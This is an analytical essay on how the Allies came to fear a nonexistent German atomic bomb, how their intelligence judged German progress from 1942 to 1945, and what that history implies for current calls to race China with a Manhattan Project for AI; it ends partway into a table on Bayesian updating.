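# Lessons for AI Competition from the Race Against a German Atomic Bomb That Did Not Exist

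## The German bomb the Allies feared and what they later found

The Manhattan Project, led by the United States with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of the people who started it believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany. German physicists worked on uranium throughout the war, but Germany had no crash program, meaning an all-out, state-backed effort to build a technology as fast as possible. The Allies became sure of this only in the last months of the war in Europe. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), argues that without the perceived German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945.

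Some people now want a Manhattan Project for AI so that the United States builds the most powerful systems before China does. Others answer that the original project raced against a German bomb that did not exist, and that the United States may be about to repeat the mistake.

### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

In the winter of 1938–39 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split the nucleus of uranium. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled Germany, helped them understand the result. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A slow chain reaction produces heat, as in a reactor, and a fast enough one produces an explosion.

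Natural uranium will not explode, but by 1941 physicists on both sides knew of two ways to get material that would. The first was to separate uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and weighs almost the same as the rest. The second was to build a reactor, where the common form, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract far more easily. A reactor project could therefore be the first half of a bomb project, and an outsider who knew only that Germany was working on a reactor could not tell what it was for.

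Physicists who had escaped from Hitler's Europe assumed, with reason, that Germany was pursuing an atomic bomb. Nuclear fission had been discovered in Berlin, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain and Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America were among the most worried. All four were émigrés of Jewish descent, which the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, considers a significant part of their fear.

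On 2 August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard, warning that uranium might make a new and extremely powerful type of bomb possible. Roosevelt approved a serious program only on 9 October 1941, after much British prodding. Popular accounts often skip this gap of more than two years. The British understood the physics better by then. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls had written a short memorandum showing how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would work. They badly underestimated how much uranium it would take, but they got the essentials right and gave officials something to act on.

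The news reaching the Allies from Germany in these years was alarming and partly true. When war broke out, the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and made it the center of research on the uses of fission. Peter Debye, its Dutch director, left for the United States rather than take German citizenship. Germany then occupied Norway, which had the world's only large plant for heavy water, a substance useful in reactors, and ordered the plant to raise its output to a ton a year. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker, 2005) reproduces a message that the émigré physicist Rudolf Ladenburg passed on in April 1941 from a colleague who had just arrived from Berlin. It warned that many German physicists under Heisenberg were working intensively on a uranium bomb and that the Americans should hurry. It also said that Heisenberg was trying to slow the work down. Walker rejects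 that claim because the documents on Heisenberg's research show no such delay, but Germany did have a project and Heisenberg was part of it.

According to Wellerstein, American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from asking whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one. The army formally set up the Manhattan Project that August, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. In December, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Early in 1943, work began on two enormous industrial sites, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee for uranium and at Hanford in Washington State for plutonium.

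### Who decided against a German bomb, and when

Writers on AI who use this history tend to attribute the German decision to Adolf Hitler and date it to June 1942. *Are you really in a race?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that warns against assuming an AI race, does so in its timeline. An article published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) says Hitler decided against a "sprint" that same month. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* leaves Hitler out but also dates the end of the idea to a meeting in June 1942.

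Walker, who researched the German records, gives a different account. From September 1939 the project belonged to Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, which spread the work over several institutes. For two years nobody pressed the scientists for a weapon, since Germany seemed to be winning without one. Then the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. On 5 December 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor, Army Ordnance called in the institute directors and asked them for the first time when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war.

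Scientists on the project answered in a 150-page report dated February 1942. They recommended an industrial effort to build a working reactor and produce bomb material, while admitting that a bomb was a rather distant prospect. Army Ordnance declined, judging that nuclear weapons would not decide the war for either side, and handed the research to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), calls this the final verdict and attributes it to Army Ordnance alone. His dates are slightly inconsistent, because he puts the decision more than half a year before the June meeting, which would be earlier than the report that he says preceded it. The decision can safely be dated only to about the winter of 1941–42.

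At the June meeting Heisenberg and his colleagues spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Without a patron, they could lose their exemption from service at the front. Heisenberg did not promise a bomb in time for the war, but he described how powerful one would be and argued that the Americans were probably working on one. According to the publisher's summary of a chapter in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Speer came away willing to support the research generously. The meeting improved the uranium project's funding prospects, though it is now remembered as the end of the German bomb.

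The confusion goes back to Heisenberg. In a 1946 article he attributed the decision to stay at laboratory scale to the meeting with Speer. Walker thinks this suited him, since he had played a large part in that meeting and wanted distance from Army Ordnance, whose scientists were in disgrace after the war. It also fitted Heisenberg's suggestion that the physicists had steered the work away from weapons, for which Walker finds no support in the documents. Still, the June date has some basis. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites Speer's memoirs for the claim that he became convinced that month that a bomb was futile, and only then backed the V-2 rocket. Speer may well have drawn that conclusion, but Army Ordnance had already turned down the industrial program by then.

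This correction matters because a spy might have heard about a dramatic refusal by Hitler, but would have been less likely to notice an ordnance office transferring a research project to another agency. The research also continued after the transfer with a powerful minister's support, so anyone abroad who looked for German uranium work after 1942 would have found some.

Historians still argue over whether the German scientists were trying to build a bomb at all. Walker says it depends on what "try" means, because the state never made the industrial effort but the scientists did what they could with what they had. Popp and his co-authors disagree sharply. They argue that nobody in the German project worked out how a bomb would function, and that the country never had an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Heisenberg's discussion of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page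 report on reactors. Both accounts agree that Germany never launched a large-scale bomb program, which is the point that concerns a rival government.

They do have different implications for how great the early danger was. Popp and colleagues calculate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means throughout the war. With luck, a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. A German bomb was therefore just about possible when the émigrés began to fear one.

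### The size of the two programs

The Manhattan Project was far larger than the German effort. Its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, many of them construction workers, and Popp and colleagues cite an estimate by Wellerstein that some 485,000 people worked on it in total. The project cost about $2 billion. More than half of that went to Oak Ridge, which by the end of the war was using close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States.

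In Germany, a few dozen scientists did the work in the first two years of the war, according to Walker's overview for the Deutsches Museum. One estimate puts the whole wartime budget at 10 million marks, which was about 4 million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate, or one five-hundredth of the American figure. Heisenberg guessed about one thousandth, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*.

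| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 125,000 at the peak | A few dozen scientists, 1939–41 |
| Cost | About $2 billion | About 10 million marks (roughly $4 million) |
| Uranium metal | About 100,000 kg in a single Oak Ridge reactor | About 13,700 kg produced in the whole war |
| Self-sustaining reactor | December 1942 | Never |
| Bombs by August 1945 | Four, counting the test device | None |

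These totals describe the programs at their end, but in the first half of 1942 they had looked much more alike. Within a month or two of each other that year, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago each built an experimental pile that gave off more neutrons than the experimenters put in. Walker calls the two projects comparable until that summer. The Americans were already using far more material, however. The Leipzig pile held about 140 kg of heavy water, while Fermi's held some 32,000 kg of graphite, which served the same purpose. Only the Americans went on to spend on an industrial scale.

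### What the Alsos Mission found

In late 1943, Groves created the Alsos Mission, a unit of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. British intelligence had by then largely stopped believing in a German bomb, but Groves was unwilling to rely on its judgment.

The Allies found the decisive evidence in November 1944, in papers that German physicists had left behind in Strasbourg, where they had a laboratory. Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who led the mission's scientific work, read the papers and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one within any reasonable time. He still wanted further confirmation, and Groves seems not to have been entirely convinced until the following spring, when Alsos teams seized the remaining German material and detained the leading scientists. In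 April 1945, in a cellar in the small town of Haigerloch, they found the reactor that Heisenberg's group had been trying to finish, which had never sustained a chain reaction. Its uranium and some of its heavy water were buried in a field.

The Alsos mission did not find everything. The historian Rainer Karlsch has since used newly found documents to argue that the German program was more advanced than previously thought. Wellerstein does not find his argument compelling but accepts that the documents point to gaps in what the mission found. This work has not revived the idea that Germany had a project comparable to the Manhattan Project.

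The Germans had misjudged their rivals too. The British held ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima was broadcast in August 1945, Heisenberg at first attributed the story to some American dilettante. He later admitted to the others that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask their government for 120,000 men.

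### A reasonable fear that outlived the facts

Between 1939 and 1941 it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Germany had the physicists, an army office in charge of the research and access to heavy water, and its work was about as advanced as the Allies'. Neither Germany nor the United States had a crash program at that point. From 1942 the belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb was false, but it continued to shape Allied policy for nearly three more years, while the Americans built most of what they had set out to build.

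Anyone comparing this history with AI has to ask which of those periods the present resembles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible American national project, which its leaders might call a Manhattan Project for AI, to build systems "far smarter than expert humans". A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

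## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI and the claims they make about China

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a state project to build superintelligence before officials took up the idea. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, the idea became widely known in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended a project of this kind that November, and in 2025 the Trump administration compared its own plans to the Manhattan Project. The texts make several claims, some much better supported than others, though supporters and critics alike tend to reduce them to the single claim that China is racing and so America must race too.

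### What the texts ask for

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but he clearly also favors the project. He argues that startups cannot keep Chinese spies away from their models, and that no chief executive should control something as powerful as superintelligence. He thinks the AI companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily, but he does not expect outright nationalization.

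His model is the period from 1939 to 1941. In his account, Szilard raises the alarm, officials ignore him, more scientists come to agree, and the government finally acts. He leaves out Germany, although Szilard wanted American officials to hurry because he feared a German bomb.

The most official call for such a project is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All twelve members voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for the project, the highest priority in the system that determines which defense orders suppliers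 must fill first. Their definition of AGI would make it hard to tell when the program had finished. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but then adds that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

The Trump administration has used the comparison more loosely. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department also posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* The department itself descends from the Manhattan Project by way of the Atomic Energy Commission.

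In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which applies AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers to scientific research. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* quotes the order's description of the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and objects that the Apollo program or the Human Genome Project would have been a more natural model for a program of discovery. The order's comparison concerns the size of the American effort and provides no information about Chinese work on AGI.

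The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, describes a contest to have the largest AI ecosystem and set the world's AI standards, and compares it to the space race. A country could win that contest by selling more chips and models than its rivals, without being the first to build AGI.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Taken together, these calls rest on four claims:

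- China is running a crash program for AGI.
- China is close to the United States.
- The first to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
- A state program is the right response.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. The race narrative makes it easy to treat them as a single claim. In that narrative, as publicly repeated, two countries are competing to reach a technology first, and the winner gains a lasting advantage.

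The German precedent bears most directly on the claim that China has a crash program, which is also the claim with the least support in the texts. Aschenbrenner did not make it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had, and that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He said he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he expected an extraordinary effort "if and when" the party grasped the importance of AGI. He advised planning as though "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" were coming. This is a worst-case assumption, to be held until someone disproves it.

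Aschenbrenner expected advances in AI to alert the Chinese Communist Party because he expected them to alert Washington. That comes close to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival knows, wants and does what one's own side does. The German case shows how this inference can fail. In the winter of 1941–42, American and German officials had much of the same physics available but reached opposite decisions about pursuing an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner's forecast may have come true since June 2024, but anyone who now repeats it as fact needs evidence from after that date.

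The commission's report contains little evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend that the United States race to build it. They do describe a Chinese strategy of subsidizing high-tech manufacturing to dominate sectors that include semiconductors, batteries, robotics and AI, but a government can pursue that kind of industrial policy without ordering an all-out effort to build AGI. The commissioners also received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published, but readers without a clearance have only Helberg's assertion.

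The commissioners wrote that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes this line, though the recommendation came from an advisory body, not Congress itself. The judgment covers emerging technologies as a group, so it doesn't measure the gap in AI. Aschenbrenner thought China was behind in AI but could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster and by stealing American algorithms. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar.

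A country can be close to its rival without running a crash program. In the spring of 1942, an observer could have correctly judged that German scientists were level with the Americans and still been wrong about what the German government intended. A country might also start a crash program because it is far behind.

*America's Superintelligence Project* calls all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If so, an American lead would be less secure than it looks, and China would plainly want to know what the labs are doing, but it would not follow that China has an all-out program of its own. The spies who got the most out of the Manhattan Project worked for the Soviet Union, while the Americans thought they were racing Germany. The information those spies passed on helped the Soviets test a bomb in August 1949.

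The German case provides much less evidence about decisive strategic advantage, because Germany never had a bomb to use. For this claim, Aschenbrenner relies on the 1991 Gulf War. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years with letting the American-led coalition defeat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligent systems doing military research could produce a similar gap within a few years, so a lead of one to three years, or possibly only months, might be decisive. He thinks such a lead could even let a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles before they were used.

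The history of the atomic bomb gives only modest support for the claim that the winner takes everything. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner could reply that the first bombs were few and that superintelligence would keep inventing new weapons. History cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how fast AI would advance and how quickly anyone could turn its inventions into working weapons. The claim still affects how people judge evidence about a rival, because those who believe it will act on much weaker signs that someone else is racing. Many of the émigrés reasoned that way in 1939.

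Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He writes that with a two-year lead, the United States could use some of that time to make sure its systems were under control, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. His argument therefore depends on knowing how large the lead is. If American leaders thought China was two months behind when it was two years behind, they would skip the precautions that he wants the lead to make possible.

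### The precedent as a warning against racing

Two years before Aschenbrenner's essays, Haydn Belfield drew the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. He compared the project with the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962, which responded to a Soviet lead that also did not exist. In both cases, he argued, brilliant and well-meaning people helped speed up the development of a dangerous technology because they believed a totalitarian rival was ahead.

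Belfield thought it plausible that the Manhattan Project had brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess, and it assumes that no other country would have made a serious attempt in the late 1940s. In its peak year the project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which he doubted any government could have justified in peacetime. He feared that people who worried about AI would one day convince themselves that there was an "AGI gap" and call for a sprint of the same relative size, which he put at about $84 billion a year.

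His essay offers three lessons. One is to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before calling for a sprint. He suggested several places to look:

- leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing
- the location and use of large computing facilities
- government spending
- the results of espionage

Another lesson is to be wary of secrecy, because it can keep a mistake from being corrected. When American intelligence found in 1961 that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, the finding was classified above Top Secret, and the build-up continued. The last lesson is that scientists have power and should not give it up easily, since neither sprint could have happened without experts to argue for it and carry it out.

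Belfield also wrote that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. This is hard to reconcile with his demand for high confidence, which the émigrés could not have met in 1939. A German bomb was still barely possible then, so waiting for proof could have been very dangerous. The demand makes more sense as a rule for continuing a project, because by 1943 the Allies had more time and better means to check what Germany was doing. Belfield accepted a similar point from a reader of his essay and replied that stopping a sprint is probably harder than never starting one.

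He and Christian Ruhl made the concession more firmly in their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, writing that some sprints are justified and that the nuclear scientists were "surely right" to lead the one in 1942 with the limited intelligence they had. They propose collecting more intelligence about rivals and reading it soberly. That would have been difficult in 1942 because Germany had made its decision so quietly.

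They expect AI to be harder to judge than older weapons because software is difficult to verify. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily on trying to copy something that may not be achievable. A rival's boasting, as well as its secrecy, could therefore lead a country to believe falsely that it is in a race.

These lessons also matter to people who accept that a national project may happen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. Wartime history suggests such a project would also need its own unit to study rivals, reporting to someone who can change the plan. Groves created the Alsos Mission only after more than a year in command.

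### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Other critics doubt that a bomb project is a useful guide to AI. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful on one point, the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. But nuclear weapons do their damage directly and have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general tool, where the harm would come later from people who misuse it.

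Germany kept its uranium work secret, so Allied intelligence had to infer its progress from fragmentary evidence. AI companies sell or publish many of their models, which outsiders can test. Anyone assessing China today therefore has a kind of evidence that Groves never had, although it covers only the models that Chinese companies choose to release.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project", the Arabic version of a Financial Times column), objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project gets the politics and the money wrong. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-led industrial policy, even though private contractors took a large share of later nuclear spending. AI grew out of the private sector's search engine and advertising technology and now depends on Wall Street. Its leading figures are businesspeople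 with large conflicts of interest. Tooze adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilization, and that the danger to humanity as a whole came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

If Tooze is right about who drives AI, it is harder to tell whether a country is racing. In Germany, one office made the decision that mattered. Companies can compete hard for customers without a government ordering a race, and an observer abroad could easily mistake that competition for a crash program. Stopping AI development would also be different from stopping the Manhattan Project. In his newsletter piece *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

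Tooze complains more broadly that historical analogies comfort people, because people choose stories that ended well. Those who invoke the Manhattan Project talk less about Hiroshima. The story of the missing German bomb can comfort people in another way, because the feared rival turns out to have been harmless. That is a good reason not to assume that China will prove harmless too.

Several writers dispute that a state program suits AI. Li (2025), in *America’s Genesis Mission*, argues that the Manhattan Project concentrated resources on a single breakthrough, which does not fit how AI develops. Zhang, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, adds that Washington is buying technology from companies instead of owning it. Li works at a state-affiliated institute in Beijing, which has an interest in playing down an American program, but Americans have made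 much the same criticism. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that the analogy with fission breaks down rather quickly, though he thinks some institutions the Manhattan Project left behind could help with AI. The wartime project shows that a government can build something enormous quickly, but by the time it did, its scientists knew what they were trying to make. AGI has no agreed design, and the commission's own definition shows how unsettled the goal is.

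Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that advocates of a crash program have misunderstood why the Manhattan Project succeeded. They attribute its success to decades of government-funded basic science and a culture of openness that attracted scientists fleeing fascism. In their view, China is now applying those lessons through steady research funding and attention to talent, while the United States risks forgetting them.

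The history supports Burnham and Fixler on talent, since émigrés from Hitler's Europe did much to start the Manhattan Project. China had not reversed the flow of scientists to the United States by 2022, when Belfield and Ruhl reported that more than 85% of Chinese PhD students there intended to stay and did so. But even if Burnham and Fixler are right about China's research policy, that policy does not show that China has a crash program. Steady funding and good scientists would help a country that wanted better factories and more exports as much as one that wanted AGI as fast as possible.

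## Judging a hidden program: how the Allies reasoned, 1942–1945

Allied officials could not inspect the German program until the Alsos teams reached Strasbourg. In 1942 they had almost no information about it and assumed the worst. By the end of 1943 they had a good deal, most of it evidence against a German bomb, but the British and the Americans disagreed about how far to rely on it.

### Estimating German progress from American progress

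On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. He reasoned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He added that "we dare not discount their knowledge". Wellerstein points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. Compton had taken the American timetable and subtracted the head start he assumed Germany had.

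Compton did have one rumor to go on, as Houghton (2013) shows in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence. On 1 June Szilard had written to him that Germany might already have a self-sustaining chain reaction. The rumor had passed from a German physicist to his son, then to a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, and then to Szilard. By mid-July Compton was writing of "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had made the reaction work. This was probably the same rumor, which was false. He guessed that their reactor had been running for two or three months, and warned that Germany might soon bombard Allied targets with radioactive material.

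Other leading scientists produced similar dates. Harold Urey, the discoverer of heavy water, thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans. He assumed that they had a one-year head start, estimated that the United States needed two years to get a uranium separation plant running, and concluded that Germany would have one running by the summer of 1943. Eugene Wigner worked from the American production plans and expected Germany to have enough material for at least one bomb by the same summer. Urey and Wigner had made much the same calculation as Compton from much the same American figures, so their estimates gave Bush no further information about Germany.

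Compton's argument was mirror-imaging. He was close to the truth about what the Germans knew, since they saw the same technical possibilities, but according to Wellerstein they judged the effort more difficult and riskier. Compton inferred what the Germans would do from what they knew, and his argument left out the men in Berlin who had to approve the money.

The method also meant that American progress made the German bomb seem closer. In the first half of 1942, American physicists found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought, and raised their estimate of its power from 600 to 2,000 tons of explosive. Houghton argues that this progress explains why alarm grew so sharply that summer, when most of the worrying facts about Germany were already old. The one important recent change in Germany, which the Americans did not know about, was that Army Ordnance had turned down an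 industrial program.

Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine but also self-serving, since the memo urged faster work on the bomb and Compton ran one of the laboratories that would do it. But Compton also asked for urgent secret service work inside Germany, which might have proved him wrong.

In July 1942 Bush began looking for places in Germany with unusual supplies of electricity and cooling water, because a plant making bomb material would need a great deal of both. He had given up by September, since Germany had plenty of power and a plant could draw on the existing grid without a new power station nearby. In December he told the secretary of war and other senior officials that "almost no real information is available". He still put Germany possibly six months or a year ahead, about what scientists had been guessing in June. He had little evidence for that figure, but he was right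 not to lower it when the search failed, because the search would probably have failed whether or not the plants existed.

### What the Allies could observe

Rudolf Peierls's memorandum with Frisch had started the British work, and British intelligence asked him early on, through an intermediary, how to find out what the Germans were doing. He sent a list of physicists to watch, with Heisenberg at the top. British intelligence replied that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that there was no record of his leaving the country. Peierls decided to do some intelligence work of his own and found that he could learn a surprising amount from a library, as he recalls in the American Institute of Physics' *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*.

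Every semester a German physics journal printed the lectures on offer at every German university. Peierls thought nobody could fake these lists, because people at a university would notice if an announced lecturer was missing. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A British or American list would have looked very different, since war work had taken so many physicists away from teaching. But Heisenberg was not lecturing, and a student in Leipzig who should have interested him thanked someone else for help with a paper. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was up to something. He also noted who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, which gave him a list of people probably involved. His overall impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program". He said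 this decades later, when he knew that Germany had not built a bomb, but the lists were available during the war.

Reginald Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, drew a similar conclusion from the dates on German research papers. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Watson, 2018) reports that papers on fission began reaching London through Sweden and Switzerland in 1942. The scientists had done the work in 1940 or 1941 but submitted it only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that Germany had kept the research secret while it considered a bomb, then lost interest and let the scientists publish. Historians now know that Army Ordnance gave up the industrial option at about the time the submissions began, which fits the dates.

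The British also had a spy, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. In June 1942 he met German physicists in a Berlin restaurant, just after their meeting with Speer. Watson writes that Rosbaud learned from them that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb, and got the news to Britain through the Norwegian resistance. He was right about the outcome, though the main decision had been made some months earlier.

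Evidence from Norway was harder to interpret. Germany did want heavy water, and Compton thought it had to be for a reactor, which might be the first half of a bomb project. But according to Watson, a resistance source at the plant reported that by the summer of 1942 the shipments were going to only two addresses, the physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested experiments. Three German physicists who visited the plant also told the resistance that nobody was working on a bomb.

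Uranium worried the Allies most. Germany controlled the mines at Joachimsthal in occupied Czechoslovakia, and in 1940 it had captured a large stock of Belgian ore, which the Allies estimated at hundreds of tons or more. Groves sent an intelligence officer, Horace Calvert, to London in January 1944, and Calvert's team compared aerial photographs to see how fast the piles of ore outside the Czech mines were growing. They also listed refineries, laboratories, pump makers and power plants, and crossed each one off only after showing that it was doing something other than atomic work. According to the Nuclear Museum, the London office was also trying to locate up to fifty German nuclear scientists.

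Decoded German radio traffic contained almost nothing about nuclear work, although it revealed a good deal about rockets, submarines and new aircraft. Watson calls the contrast "starkly revealing". Charles Frank, who worked in British scientific intelligence, was more cautious in the American Institute of Physics' *Charles Frank describes keeping track of nuclear work being done in Germany*. He thought the Allies could fairly reliably rule out a project big enough to be close to building bombs. But the Germans might have banned radio entirely for something so secret, which would have made the best British source useless. The most his colleagues could say was, "It looks to us on all the evidence available that they're not."

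In September 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested another test, measuring the radioactivity of rivers a few miles below any suspicious plant, because a reactor might release radioactive cooling water. The Americans had no one inside Germany to collect the water, so the test had to wait for the invasion. In 1944 Goudsmit used river samples along with interviews, inspections of laboratories and the captured papers.

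### The British conclusion and the American reply

British intelligence had decided by late 1943 that Germany's uranium work would not produce a bomb during the war. Wellerstein gives two main reasons. The British could follow Heisenberg's movements far too easily for a man running a secret weapons project, and they saw no attempt to build industry on the scale a wartime bomb would need. They passed this assessment on to the Manhattan Project.

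Watson accuses the British of having known this for well over a year and kept it from the Americans, who might otherwise have decided not to build the bomb. But he also says that many people in London wanted the Allies to have a bomb whatever Germany did, which weakens the accusation. Even if the British had told the Americans sooner, the project would already have been under way, because Roosevelt had agreed to go from research to production on 17 June 1942, only days after the physicists' meeting in Berlin. When the British did share their conclusion, it had no immediate effect.

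Groves, whom the army had put in charge of all atomic intelligence in September 1943, answered on 17 January 1944 in a letter to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon and that the "indirect and negative evidence" supported this view. But he would not accept that conclusion as final while there were definite grounds for doubt. There were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had shown an early interest in the problem. Both points "must be explained away", he wrote, before the Allies could safely disregard the threat.

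In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". A month earlier, Groves had called German use of the weapon unlikely. Both statements could be true, since a country can be racing and still be unlikely to finish in time, but the congressmen got the more alarming one. When Stimson briefed some of them again in June, he said that the United States *had been* in a serious race and that Germany had probably been ahead at first. Bush told them that the Americans were probably well ahead after the heavy bombing of German industry.

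Wellerstein reads the change of tense as a sign that officials were now using the German threat to justify what they had already done. No single discovery explains the change, because the Strasbourg papers were still five months away. Officials were still taking precautions, and some American officers went ashore in Normandy that month with Geiger counters in case the Germans had spread radioactive material. By the end of the year even scientists at Los Alamos seem to have understood that Germany would not be the target, though only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left.

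### How much a failed search should count

Groves and the British largely agreed on what the evidence was. To see where they differed, it helps to put numbers on it. Suppose an official in 1943 thinks it 50% likely that Germany has a crash program. Spies and aerial photographs then turn up no trace of a large industrial effort. Suppose the chance of finding nothing is 0.2 if there is a crash program, since the Germans might have hidden it well, and 0.95 if there is none, which allows for an occasional false alarm. These figures are invented, but the method is standard. The probability of a crash program after the search is

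(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.1 ÷ 0.575, or about 17%.

If a second search of a completely independent kind also finds nothing, the same calculation starting from 17% gives about 4%.

How far the official's estimate should move depends on how different the two chances are. Finding nothing is nearly five times as likely without a crash program as with one, so it is fairly strong evidence against a crash program. Bush's 1942 survey of power supplies would have found nothing either way, so both chances were close to 1 and the official should have stayed near 50%. The same check applies to any failed search, including a search for an AI program, though an AI program would leave different traces.

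Someone who begins more worried takes longer to reassure. An official who starts at 90% is at 65% after one empty search, 29% after two and 8% after three. Reasonable people who disagreed widely in 1942 should therefore have been converging by 1944, if the searches were independent.

The searches were not fully independent. Frank's worry about radio is an example, because a government determined enough to keep a project off the air would probably have hidden it from spies and cameras too. We can add this to the example by assuming a 10% chance that a crash program is so well hidden that no search can find it. Otherwise, each search misses it one time in nine, which keeps the overall chance that the first search misses it at 0.2. The last column of the table shows the result.

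| Searches that found nothing | Start at 50%, independent | Start at 90%, independent | Start at 50%, with a 10% chance of perfect concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
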